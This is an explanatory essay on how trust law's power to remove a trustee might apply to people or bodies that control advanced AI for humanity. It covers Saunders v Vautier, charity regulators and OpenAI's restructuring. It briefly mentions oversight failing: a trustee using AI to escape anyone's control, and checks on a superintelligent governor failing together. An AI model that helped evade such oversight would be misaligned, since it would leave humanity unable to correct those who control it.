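# Who can remove a trustee when the beneficiaries are all of humanity

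## What does it mean to hold advanced AI in trust, and what is a power of removal?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person owns and manages property for the benefit of someone else. Families use trusts to look after an inheritance until children grow up, and charities and pension funds use them to manage money for large numbers of people. The manager has legal control of the property and the beneficiaries do not, so trust law provides ways to remove a manager who fails them. The right to dismiss the manager is called a power of removal.

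The same idea could apply to advanced AI. Whoever controls the most capable systems would hold that control for all of humanity, with a duty to use it for everyone's benefit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already answers to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects members of the company's board. Both bodies have a mandate to serve humanity, so the question of who could dismiss the people on them already applies.

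### A house for two children

Suppose Ruth's will leaves her house to her friend Daniel to hold for her children, Clara, who is twenty, and Ben, who is nine. Daniel must rent out the house, spend the income on the children's upkeep and schooling, and transfer the house to them when Ben turns twenty-one. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and sets its terms. Daniel is the trustee, and Clara and Ben are the beneficiaries. Ruth also names her sister Judith as protector, someone who supervises the trustee and may have the power to replace him.

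Lawyers have no settled term for Judith's role. "Trust protector", "trust adviser" and "trust director" are all in common use, according to the preface to a model law on the subject, which appears in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1468*. Judith's powers depend on what Ruth wrote. Common powers include vetoing investments, amending the terms of the trust and removing or replacing the trustee, according to Greenleaf Trust (2026), a Michigan trust company.

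Daniel's name is on the deed, but he holds the house in trust. Under Britain's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which gives effect to the Hague Trusts Convention, trust assets form a fund separate from the trustee's own estate, so Daniel's personal creditors cannot take the house.

Daniel may not treat the house as his own because he has a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for another person's benefit. Utah has a typical version of these rules, based on the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted with changes. Under the Utah Code's *Duties and Power of Trustee* (2025), Daniel must run the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries, treat the two children impartially and take the care that a prudent person would. The Utah Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing with Trustee* (2025) defines a breach of trust as a trustee's violation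 of a duty owed to a beneficiary. Daniel would commit a breach if he rented the house to his own son at half the market rate.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An AI trustee, by analogy, is a person or human institution, not an AI system, that controls advanced AI and must use that control for humanity's benefit. A trustee's duties apply fairly well here. The duty of loyalty would forbid an AI trustee to use the technology to enrich itself, and the duty of impartiality would forbid it to favour its own country. It is harder to find equivalents for the other parts of a trust.

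Advanced AI has no settlor like Ruth, who owned the house and had clear wishes about it. No one has ever owned advanced AI on humanity's behalf and then handed it over. The closest match in the Utah Code's *Creation, Validity, Modification, and Termination of a Trust* (2025) is an owner's declaration that it now holds its own property as trustee, which resembles a company's pledge that its technology will serve humanity. But then the settlor and the trustee are the same party, and the trustee has written the terms meant to restrain it. A legislature could instead impose a trust by statute. However, the Hague convention covers only trusts created voluntarily, so other countries would probably have no duty under it to recognise a trust that one state forced on an unwilling developer.

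Advanced AI is also a more unusual kind of property. Control of it depends on model weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix how a model behaves), on the computing power to run a model and train its successors, and on decision rights, such as the authority to release a system. Weights are a file, so a trustee who hands them over may keep a copy, which Daniel can't do with the house. Much of the computing power may belong to other companies, which rent it out under contract. Decision rights belong to whoever holds a particular office. Trust law has a partial precedent for handling them. Where a trust is the sole owner of a company, a Utah trustee must appoint directors who will run the company in the beneficiaries' best interests.

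Clara and Ben are easy to list as beneficiaries, but humanity includes billions of people who have never heard of the trustee, as well as people not yet born. The law can partly handle this. In Utah, a private trust needs a beneficiary who can be identified now or in the future, but a charitable trust, which serves a purpose that benefits the community, does not. The Utah Code's *Representation* (2025) lets a parent, or anyone with a substantially identical interest, act for an unborn child if they have no conflict of interest with the child. Failing that, a court can appoint a representative. But people alive today may want to take risks with AI for quick benefits, and people born in 2200 would bear some of the harm, so it is hard to think of anyone now living who has no conflict of interest with them.

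The trust originated in English law, but similar institutions may exist in other legal traditions, which makes its origin somewhat less of a concern for a body that serves people everywhere. The Hague Conference on Private International Law's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026) surveys 42 countries for institutions that may meet the Hague Trusts Convention's description of a trust, including foundations and the waqf, an endowment in Islamic law.

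Humanity would not have chosen its AI trustee, but that need not make the trustee illegitimate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews theories that base a state's authority on fiduciary duty. It notes that these theories require the fiduciary to act in the interest of the governed and the arrangement to stay revocable, but do not require the governed to choose who governs them. The paper is about a superintelligent AI that governs, while the theories are about human governments. If they are right that the arrangement must be revocable, the power of removal provides much of the justification that consent provides elsewhere, and an AI trustee whom nobody can dismiss has a weak claim to its position, however well it behaves.

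### Overruling, removing, replacing, terminating

A complaint about a trustee can end in quite different ways.

| Act | The house | Control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling one decision | A court cancels the cheap lease. Daniel stays. | Someone blocks the release of one model. The AI trustee stays. |
| Removing the trustee | Daniel loses his office. The trust continues. | The AI trustee loses its authority. The duty to serve humanity continues. |
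| Replacing the trustee | Someone appoints Helen in Daniel's place. | Someone chooses who controls the AI next. |
| Terminating the trust | Clara and Ben own the house outright. | Nobody holds the AI for humanity any longer, and someone must settle what becomes of it. |

A Utah judge who finds a breach of trust has separate powers to void a single act, suspend the trustee, remove him, or appoint a "special fiduciary" to take possession of the trust property.

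Removal and replacement are the easiest to confuse because one normally follows the other, but different people can hold the two powers. Under the Utah Code's *Office of Trustee* (2025), a vacancy in a private trust goes first to a successor named in the trust's terms, failing that to someone the beneficiaries choose unanimously, and failing that to someone the court appoints. If Judith can dismiss Daniel but has no say in who follows him, she has little to gain from dismissing him for selfish reasons. If she also chooses his successor, she can replace him with her husband. When the trust holds advanced AI rather than a family's house, a body with both powers can decide who controls the technology.

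Terminating a trust is more drastic than removing its trustee, because the beneficiaries also lose the trust's protection. If Ben owns half a house outright at nine, Daniel can no longer mismanage it, but no trustee has a duty to look after it for Ben.

### The six steps of a removal

A clause that allows someone to dismiss the trustee does not dismiss anybody. For Daniel to go, six things have to happen:

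1. Someone notices that the trustee is failing.
2. That person has standing, the legal right to bring this complaint before a court.
3. They obtain evidence.
4. A removing body, meaning whoever holds the power to dismiss, decides against the trustee.
5. Someone carries out the decision.
6. A successor takes over.

The power can fail at any of them, including noticing. Clara is studying abroad and Ben is a child, so neither may ever learn what rent Daniel's son pays. Utah trustees must keep beneficiaries reasonably informed, but the terms of a trust can waive this duty, and Ruth trusted Daniel. The children have a right to a yearly report if they request one, but they have little reason to ask if they suspect nothing.

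A neighbour knows local rents and has seen who moved in, but he lacks standing. In Utah, only the settlor, a cotrustee or a beneficiary with a sufficiently direct interest may ask the court to remove a trustee, although the court may act on its own initiative. Ruth is dead, Daniel has no cotrustee and Ben is too young to sue for himself, which leaves Clara. If Daniel lets her use the top floor for free, she may prefer to keep quiet, and her conflict of interest would prevent her from acting for Ben.

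Judith can avoid this obstacle if the will gives her the power to dismiss Daniel, since she then decides the matter herself. In *Removal of Trustees*, a talk from the ACTEC Foundation, an American body of trust lawyers, Jim Milton mentions this kind of removal, under the terms of the trust, and two others. A court can remove a trustee for cause, and some statutes let the settlor and all the beneficiaries remove one by agreement.

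Anyone who complains needs evidence, and Daniel has the lease and the bank statements. He must keep adequate records, and a court can order him to account, but if he has kept none, Clara may be able to prove very little. She also has only six months to sue him for breach once he has sent her a report that adequately discloses the problem and states the deadline.

Even if she reaches a judge in time, the judge may remove Daniel for a serious breach, unfitness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, but does not have to. One cheap lease might count as a breach but not a serious one, in which case Daniel repays the missing rent and stays. A trustee who defends a case in good faith recovers his legal costs from the trust even when he loses, so the children may pay for his lawyers as well as their own. If Judith makes the decision instead, the risk is capture, which means that the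 trustee, or an outside interest that wants the trustee's power, controls the removing body. Daniel could have that control over Judith if, for example, she owes him money.

A decision to remove a trustee then has to take effect. In Utah, a removed trustee must hand over the property without delay, and until he does, he keeps the powers needed to protect it. Suppose Daniel instead stays on the deed and sells the house to someone who pays a fair price and doesn't know about the court's order. The law protects that buyer from liability as if Daniel were still the trustee, so the children may lose the house and be left with a claim against Daniel.

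Finally, someone has to take over as trustee. If Ruth named no successor, Clara and whoever represents Ben cannot agree on one, and nobody asks the court to choose, then nobody collects the rent or fixes the leaking roof. In Utah, a new trustee is responsible for making the old one hand over the property, so Daniel can also hold on to the house more easily while there is no new trustee.

Because every step has to succeed, a removal power can look strong at each step and still be weak overall. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole removal would work in 0.9⁶ of cases, or about 53%. Independence is a generous assumption, because Daniel's control of the records obstructs both noticing and proof. Rost finds a more extreme form of this problem with a superintelligent governor, where checks that are ordinarily independent begin to fail together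 because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. A human AI trustee may have something close to a superintelligence at its disposal when it answers questions about its own conduct, and the removing body may not.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A removal can succeed at every step and still be a mistake. Suppose Daniel is honest, and Clara wants a quick sale while Ben still needs the rent for school. If Clara gets Daniel dismissed for refusing to sell, that is wrongful removal, the dismissal of a trustee who should have stayed. The opposite error is failure to remove, which means keeping a trustee who should have been dismissed.

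Any rule that makes courts less likely to remove a good trustee tends to make them more likely to keep a bad one, and vice versa. American courts lean towards keeping the trustee. Greenleaf Trust reports that the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, refers to a "clear showing" before a court removes a trustee. It also reports that in *In re McKinney* (2013), a Pennsylvania court required clear and convincing proof, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Temporary measures can reduce the harm from either error. A Utah court, for example, can suspend a trustee while it decides, which limits the damage a bad trustee can do and harms a good one less than removal would.

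With a house, either error mostly costs money. A court can order Daniel to repay what he took, or reappoint him if it was wrong to remove him. With advanced AI, either error may be impossible to correct. A trustee who stays too long might use the technology to escape anyone's control, while a wrongful removal might hand the technology to whoever arranged it. The high standard of proof that suits a house is not obviously right for AI, but a low standard would encourage anyone who wants the trustee's place to seek a removal.

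### Removal as a part of accountability

Removal is one of several ways to hold a powerful person to account, and it depends on the others. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. It usually has three stages. The actor must tell the forum what he has done, the forum can question him, and it can then pass judgement, after which he may face consequences. Rost condenses this into transparency, answerability and "sanctionability". Noticing a failing and obtaining evidence require the first two. Deciding to remove the actor, carrying out the removal and replacing him belong to the third.

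Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He does not count consultation either, because it gathers views before a decision without requiring anyone to answer for the result. By this standard, an AI developer that publishes safety reports and asks the public about its plans is transparent and perhaps responsive, but not yet accountable. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment of the same three elements, points out that they need not vary together, so a trustee can produce very detailed reports and still face no risk of consequences.

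Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because consequences are possible, whether or not anyone imposes them. A power of removal can therefore constrain a trustee without ever being used, as long as the trustee believes that it would succeed. The consequences can also be milder than dismissal, such as a veto over a single decision or the embarrassment of having to explain oneself on television. The body demanding the account does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

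In Bovens's account, the forum need not be the party on whose behalf the actor works. Courts judge officials to whom they never delegated any power, and professional associations discipline their members in the same way. This matters for a trust with billions of beneficiaries, because a body other than humanity as a whole could judge the trustee. That body would still need legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for the people its decision binds, and the ability to enforce a decision does not supply that right.

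## Why can humanity not end the trust itself, as ordinary beneficiaries can?

Ordinary beneficiaries can sometimes get rid of a trustee without a judge or a protector. In England, and in many places that took their trust law from it, they can end the trust and take the property, even if the trustee has done nothing wrong. If humanity could do the same with advanced AI, it would matter much less who else could remove the trustee.

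### The rule in Saunders v Vautier

The right to end a trust takes its name from *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841. A man's will left East India Company stock on trust for a child. The trustees had to save the income until the child turned 25 and then give him everything. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for the whole fund, and Lord Langdale decided that he could have it. Wilde (2023) writes in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* that Lord Langdale did not claim to be deciding anything new.

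Later judges extended the case into a much wider rule that lets beneficiaries override any term of a trust, not just a delay in payment. In a companion article, *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply* (2023), Wilde describes *Re Skinner's Trusts* (1860), in which a man left manuscripts on trust for his grandson, with £1,000 towards printing them. He hoped that sales would help to pay for college. It was doubtful that the book would make a profit, and the grandson won the right to take the £1,000 instead.

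The wider rule applies only if the beneficiaries are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to everything in the trust, and all agree. A settlor cannot exclude the rule by forbidding the beneficiaries to use it, but can avoid it by giving them less than everything in the trust.

In the example of Ruth's house, English law would let Clara and Ben demand the property when Ben turns eighteen, three years before Ruth wanted them to have it. But suppose Ruth had left Ben's share to a cousin if Ben died before twenty-one. The cousin would then have to agree too, however unlikely he was to inherit. If Ruth had named Ben's future children instead of a cousin, Clara and Ben could not demand the property on their own.

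Judges usually justify the rule by saying that the beneficiaries are in substance the owners, and that owners may do as they like with their property. Lord Langdale later gave a more practical reason. A beneficiary with an absolute right to a fund can already sell that right, but at a discount because the buyer has to wait, so making the beneficiary wait only costs him money.

Wilde doubts that ownership explains the rule, because the people who use it are often not owners. He thinks it is better to say that the rule makes them owners. The House of Lords was also unconvinced by the usual explanation in 1895, but considered the rule too well settled to question. Lord Langdale's practical reason does not apply to AI, since nobody can sell an eight-billionth share in the control of a model. The ownership reason applies only if humanity in some sense owns the technology, which is at best a moral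 claim that no court has recognised.

### American law protects the settlor's purpose

Many American courts reject the English rule. In *Claflin v. Claflin*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1889, Wilbur Claflin had left a third of the residue of his personal estate in trust for his son Adelbert, who would receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and then sued for the remainder. The court accepted that the money was his alone but still made him wait. His father had a right to attach lawful conditions to a gift, and the court thought these conditions had some use because Adelbert was less likely to squander the money while the trustees held it.

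Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code, the model statute behind Utah's trust law, takes a similar approach. Under West Virginia's version, *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, a court must end the trust if the settlor and all the beneficiaries agree. If only the beneficiaries agree, the court can end the trust only if continuing it is not necessary to achieve any "material purpose".

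Applying this to AI would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the terms. Suppose a developer declares itself trustee and says the trust's purpose is to guide AI safely through the next hundred years. If a court accepted that as a material purpose, humanity could not end the trust early without the developer's consent, even by unanimous agreement. But, as with Adelbert, a settlor might reasonably want to stop people alive today from squandering the technology at the expense of people born later.

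### Children, and the arithmetic of unanimity

The English rule is more generous to beneficiaries, but humanity meets none of its three conditions. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under eighteen, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and cannot give legally effective consent. Even in family trusts, it is relatively rare for all the possible beneficiaries to be of age, according to the Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier*, a paper on whether the Canadian province should keep the rule. A family can wait until its youngest child grows up, but humanity will always include children because about 132 million are born each year.

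Unanimity is even further out of reach. Suppose that each of 8 billion people would agree to end the trust with probability 0.999999, so that only one person in a million refuses. The expected number of refusals is

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.999999) = 8,000.

If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing to end the trust, the probability that nobody refuses is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴. Unanimity would be as likely as not only if each person's chance of refusing were about one in 11.5 billion. People do not decide independently, since a scandal could turn billions of them against a trustee at the same time, so the real probability of unanimity is higher. But the expected number of refusals is 8,000 whether or not they decide independently.

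The arithmetic also assumes that everyone answers honestly, which they may not. A person whose refusal can block everyone else can ask for something in return for agreeing, and a trustee who wants to stay only has to win over one person. The trustee may not even have to do that, because the people who run it are human and therefore beneficiaries, so unanimity would require them to vote for their own dismissal.

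### Rusnano and the open class

The remaining condition is that the beneficiaries are together entitled to all the trust property. Lawyers call a class of beneficiaries open if more people can join it, and closed if not. A dispute in Guernsey tested whether the members of an open class can end a trust.

Rusnano Capital AG, a Swiss company in liquidation, was the only named beneficiary of the RN Pharma Trust, which mainly held shares in Pro Bono Bio. The trustees had a power to add other beneficiaries but had never used it. In 2018, Rusnano asked Guernsey's Royal Court to end the trust and give it the shares. It relied on section 53(3) of Guernsey's trusts law, which allows this where "all the beneficiaries are in existence and have been ascertained". The trustee replied that the section merely restated the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, and that under English law a power to add beneficiaries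 prevents anyone from using that rule.

Rusnano won in 2019, and again on appeal that December. The courts held that someone whom the trustees might add later is not a beneficiary until they add him (Ogier, *Legal update*, 2020). According to XXIV Old Buildings, the barristers' chambers that assisted Rusnano's advocates, the deputy bailiff who first heard the case thought it arguable that Rusnano could have succeeded under the English authorities, even though the trustees might have added anyone in the world. But the Court of Appeal sent the case back to the Royal Court, which still had discretion to refuse Rusnano's request.

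The decision alarmed trust lawyers because of "Red Cross trusts". In these trusts, a settlor keeps a family's name off the documents by naming only a charity, often the Red Cross, and relies on the trustees to add the family later. If *Rusnano* was right, the charity could take everything first. The appeal judges thought this fear exaggerated. Many of the charities do not know they have been named, and trustees could prevent the problem by adding more beneficiaries.

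Legislators nevertheless reversed the result. Under the Privy Council's *Trusts (Jersey) Amendment Law 2026*, in force since March 2026, beneficiaries in Jersey cannot use this right if anyone else could still become a beneficiary, or if the trust's terms also provide for a purpose. Guernsey's parliament approved a similar change in May 2026, according to Mourant's *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law* (2026), though officials still had to draft the legislation. The point remains formally open in England. Appleby's *Saunders v Vautier where the beneficial class is not closed* (2021) describes Mr Justice Foxton's non-binding view that a power to add beneficiaries blocks the rule unless the trustee gives up that power.

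Humanity is an open class, and it stays open without any action by a trustee. If a vote on ending the trust lasted a month, about 11 million beneficiaries would be born before it closed. The *Rusnano* approach would avoid this problem by counting only the people alive on a particular day, which would make the rule slightly easier to satisfy, though still practically impossible. But it would also let those people take all the trust property, leaving nothing for anyone born later. Appleby makes the same objection to the original decision, that existing beneficiaries could irretrievably damage the interests of those who might join them. The objection is stronger for humanity, because a trustee may never use a power to add beneficiaries, whereas more people will almost certainly be born.

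### Why charities are different

A lawyer might suggest that a trust for humanity should be a charity. A charity does not need identifiable beneficiaries, so it has no group of owners who could combine to end it. In 2018, England's Court of Appeal remarked that it was hard to see how *Saunders v Vautier* could apply to a charity.

Wilde shows that this is only partly right, because courts have let charities use the original, narrow rule for more than a century. In *Wharton v Masterman* (1895), a will made several charities wait for their money until the last of a group of annuitants died, and the House of Lords let them claim the surplus income immediately. In a 1985 case, a judge indicated that the Attorney General could also demand early payment on behalf of charity in general, although a judge in 1936 had refused to allow this for hospitals that nobody had yet chosen.

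But these cases are about when a charity receives its money. Wilde argues that the wider rule, which would let someone take the property and abandon the purpose, does not apply to charities. Section 411 covers only noncharitable trusts. So if an AI trust is charitable, the people it serves cannot end it, and a public official is responsible for enforcing it.

### Can the law repair the conditions?

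The UK Parliament's *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* allows English courts to approve changes to a trust on behalf of children and others who lack the capacity to agree, and on behalf of people who may become entitled later, including the unborn. In one judgment published by The National Archives, a High Court judge approved a compromise over four family settlements on behalf of the children and all unborn beneficiaries, so the number of children is not an obstacle in itself. The court must normally be satisfied that the change benefits the people on whose behalf it approves it. That is largely a matter of money and tax for a family fortune, but for AI a judge would have to decide whether people born in 2200 are better off with a particular trustee or without one, and those people would lose any say in the decision.

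The Act does not let a court overrule an adult of sound mind who refuses consent. If one in a million of the world's 5.8 billion adults refused, 5,800 people would prevent the trust from ending. Some legislatures let a court overrule them. Under section 411, an American court can end a trust without unanimous consent if it could have done so with everyone's consent and is satisfied that the dissenters will be adequately protected. The States of Guernsey's *Trusts Law Amendments* (2026) proposes a power to vary a trust for the benefit of the beneficiaries as a whole when one uncooperative beneficiary refuses, or when asking everyone would cost too much. Under such powers, a judge decides what is good for the beneficiaries instead of letting them decide for themselves, and it is unclear which judge could do that for humanity.

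For AI, replacing the trustee has an advantage over ending the trust. If humanity ended the trust, the trustee would have to distribute control of advanced AI among 8 billion people, which hardly anyone wants. Most critics of a trustee would prefer a better trustee. Before 1996, English beneficiaries who met every condition of *Saunders v Vautier* could end the trust but could not tell the trustees whom to appoint, as a court decided in *Re Brockbank* (1948). Section 19 of the Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996 now lets them direct a trustee in writing to retire, and choose the replacement.

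Section 19 changes what beneficiaries can demand, but they must still all be adults of sound mind, together be entitled to all the trust property, and agree unanimously. The section also does not apply if the trust's terms name someone else to appoint trustees, and an AI trustee that writes its own terms would probably name someone.

A majority vote would overcome the refusals, but it would remove the protection that unanimity gives a minority. How much that matters depends on what the majority can do. If 51% of beneficiaries could end a trust and share out the property, the other 49% could lose everything. With only a power to dismiss the trustee, the majority would leave the others as beneficiaries, and the next trustee would owe them the same duties. A majority therefore has a better claim to remove a trustee than to end a trust. A vote would still leave out children and the unborn, and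 someone would have to organise it among people who live under nearly 200 governments.

The last possibility is representation, in which a smaller number of people decide for everyone else. This solves the practical problem, since a hundred representatives can meet and vote, but humanity no longer holds the power itself. Representatives may have their own interests, and a trustee can bribe or threaten a hundred people far more easily than 8 billion.

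### Locke's argument that the people may dismiss their trustee

All of these obstacles are legal. Perhaps humanity has a right to remove its trustee anyway, whether or not any statute provides for it. John Locke, the English philosopher, argued something like this about governments in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). The argument is in sections 149 and 240 to 242, and it goes roughly as follows:

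1. A legislature has only a "fiduciary power", which the people gave it for certain ends, chiefly the protection of their lives, liberty and property.
2. Power given for an end is limited by that end. If the holder plainly neglects or opposes the end, he forfeits the power, and it returns to those who gave it.
3. The people therefore keep a supreme power to remove or alter the legislature when it acts against their trust.
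4. Someone must judge whether it has done so. In private life, the person who appoints a deputy judges whether the deputy has done his job, so the people should judge their government.
5. If the ruler rejects that judgement, there is no higher authority on earth to appeal to. Each person must then judge for himself whether to "appeal to heaven", by which Locke means resistance by force.

The conclusion that the people may remove their government follows fairly easily from the first two premises, and most of the difficulty is in applying those premises to AI. Locke's people gave their government its power and so can take it back, but advanced AI has no such settlor to whom its power could return. One could reply that the developer's promise to serve humanity creates the duty, or that, as fiduciary theories of the state hold, the duty does not depend on who appointed the trustee. But then the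 argument no longer rests on the people having given the power away, and its defenders need another reason why the beneficiaries, rather than an independent court, should judge the trustee.

Locke's comparison with private life is also inexact. He writes of a "trustee or deputy" as if they were the same thing, but a person can normally dismiss his own agent at any time, while a settlor usually cannot dismiss a trustee unless the terms of the trust allow it. Ruth could have sacked an estate agent, but if she had set up the trust during her lifetime, she might have had to go to court to remove Daniel. Private law gives beneficiaries a direct power of the kind Locke describes mainly when they meet the conditions of *Saunders v Vautier*, which humanity does not meet.

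### Can an unorganised multitude judge anything?

Even if humanity has the right to judge a trustee, it may not be able to act as a judge. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a multitude becomes a single actor only when someone represents it. Until then, it is many people with different opinions. On this view, "the people shall be judge" does not identify a judge, and in practice whoever claims to speak for the people will decide.

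Even if everyone on earth could vote on whether to dismiss an AI trustee, the result could depend on how the organisers set up the vote. Suppose that dismissal requires both that the trustee breached its duty and that the breach was serious. A third of voters think there was a serious breach. Another third think there was a breach, but a minor one. The rest think there was no breach, but that such conduct would have been serious if it had happened. Two-thirds therefore believe there was a breach, and two-thirds believe that conduct of this kind is serious, but only one-third would dismiss the trustee. A majority vote on each question separately would remove the trustee, while a single majority vote on dismissal would not. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in *Group Agency* (2011). Someone has to choose the procedure before humanity can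 have a collective view, and humanity has no agreed way to choose one.

Locke has a partial answer. He separates society from government, so a people can lose its government without dissolving into individuals. People who form a society agree to let the majority decide, because the consent of every individual is "next to impossible ever to be had" (section 98). He says illness and business keep many people away from the public assembly, a problem that is worse with 8 billion people than with one nation.

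This works for a people who already belong to one political society. But Locke thought that independent states, like individuals without a government, have no common authority above them. In section 128 he calls mankind "one community" under the law of nature, but its members have not agreed to obey a majority. A global majority that dismissed an AI trustee therefore could not claim that the minority had already consented to the procedure.

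Another answer is that the people do not need to act as one. Locke says in section 241 that every man is judge for himself. If enough individuals separately conclude that a ruler has betrayed them, they can stop obeying him. Rulers depend on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so mass refusal can bring one down without a vote. An AI trustee depends on engineers, customers and electricity suppliers, and could fall in the same way. But advanced AI may do much of the work for which rulers used to need people, in which case refusal loses its force as the technology improves. Refusal also removes the old trustee without choosing a successor.

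A people without a recognised procedure for removing a trustee can improvise one, as happened in England after James II fled in 1688. There was no lawful parliament to remove him, but an assembly known as the Convention met in early 1689, declared the throne vacant and offered it to William of Orange and his wife Mary. Locke presented his Two Treatises of Government as a defence of the result. But only a small share of English adults could vote for the Convention's members, and William, the outsider who replaced James as trustee, had driven him out after arriving with an army.

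Even if humanity cannot exercise the power itself, it may still have the right. Ben, at nine, cannot sue Daniel, but he still has rights against him, and someone else can sue on his behalf. In the same way, a court, council or official could hold the power of removal and use it on humanity's behalf. This seems to be the best reply to Hobbes, who agreed that a multitude can act through a representative. But it creates a regress, because by Locke's reasoning the removing body would itself hold a fiduciary power, so someone would have to be able to remove it too.

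## Can attorneys general and charity regulators act for all of humanity?

Charity law has dealt for centuries with beneficiaries who cannot act for themselves. Suppose Ruth had left her house to shelter homeless people in her town. Nobody could list those people in advance, and none of them would have a better claim to a bed than the others. If Daniel rented the house to his son instead, a court would probably decide that no homeless person had a direct enough interest to sue. The law therefore lets the state sue on behalf of the public, through the Attorney General in England and each state's attorney general in the United States.

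Giving the role to one official also protects trustees, who could otherwise face a lawsuit from anyone who disliked their decisions. But if the official does nothing, often only fellow trustees and, in some states, donors can act.

An American attorney general can demand documents from a charity, sue to recover misspent money, and ask a court to remove its directors or dissolve it, though the details vary by state. New York's non-profit statute lets the attorney general sue to remove a director for cause. Delaware's corporation statute lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but that would end the whole institution. The statute's section on removing a single director provides for a suit by the corporation or a stockholder, after a conviction or an earlier judgment against that director.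 The attorney general would therefore probably have to rely on the court's general authority over charities to dismiss a few directors of a Delaware charity.

### Four years to bar one man

A New York case gives some idea of how long this takes. In August 2020, Letitia James, the state's attorney general, sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in New York. She alleged that its leaders had spent its money on themselves, and asked the court to dissolve the association and bar its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, from running it.

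The association filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and announced that it would move its charter there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy that May because its purpose was to gain an advantage over New York's regulators. In March 2022, Justice Joel Cohen threw out the request to dissolve the association because the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed its own members and donors. LaPierre announced his resignation days before the trial began in January 2024. The jury found that he had cost the association $5.4 million, and in July 2024 Cohen barred him from any paid position there for ten years.

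James won most of what she could reasonably have hoped for, but LaPierre kept his job for more than three years after she sued. That would be a long time to leave a failing trustee in charge of advanced AI. Critics could also accuse James of political bias, because she had called the association "a terrorist organization" while running for office in 2018. The court was a useful check on her, because a jury decided whether the association's leaders had done wrong and a judge refused the most extreme remedy.

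### A regulator that dismisses trustees itself

The procedure is faster in England and Wales, where the Charity Commission, which regulates about 170,000 charities, can remove a trustee without going to court. Under the Charities Act 2011, it first opens a statutory inquiry. If it finds misconduct or mismanagement, it can suspend a trustee while it investigates, appoint an interim manager to run the charity, and then remove the trustee. A removed trustee generally cannot serve any other charity, but can appeal to a tribunal.

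The Commission thus carries out several of the six steps of a removal itself, since it gathers the evidence, makes the decision and issues the order. Compared with New York, this makes it less likely that a trustee who should be removed will stay in office, but more likely that a trustee will be wrongly removed, because the trustee may be out of office before any judge has considered the case. The Commission can also appoint a replacement for a trustee it has removed, which no American attorney general can do alone.

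The 2011 Act forbids ministers to direct the Commission's work, but a minister appoints its chair. The risk of political influence is fairly small for an ordinary charity, because few governments care who runs it, but governments would care a great deal about who runs the most capable AI.

### How Delaware came to represent all of humanity

The American model already applies to one AI developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

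Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents humanity because OpenAI's founders incorporated in Delaware and made benefiting humanity their mission, not because humanity chose her. An AI developer can therefore influence who will supervise it by choosing where to incorporate, and it can avoid charity law by not becoming a charity.

Jennings had the most influence when OpenAI wanted something from her. In 2024, OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of its business. She opened a review that October, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 and kept the non-profit in control. On 28 October 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions from both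 states. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counted 20 conditions in all.

Under these conditions, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and this one has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security, its directors must consider only that mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The company must give the Foundation access to its research, models and employees. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes in how it is governed.

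The power to appoint and remove people differs at each level.

| Position | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of OpenAI Group PBC | The Foundation alone | The Foundation |
| Members of the Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |
| Directors of the Foundation | The Foundation's existing directors | Their fellow directors, or a court at an attorney general's request |
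| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Voters in each state | Voters in each state, or the legislature by impeachment |

The Foundation's board members choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such board members "agents without principals". They argue that OpenAI cannot easily abandon this arrangement because it began as a non-profit and two states still regulate it. The attorneys general therefore keep the board in place, and they are also nearly the only outsiders who could ask a court to remove its members. Critics usually worry that such boards will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that a board with no one above it may also do too much and damage its own mission, which is another reason for someone to have the power to remove its members.

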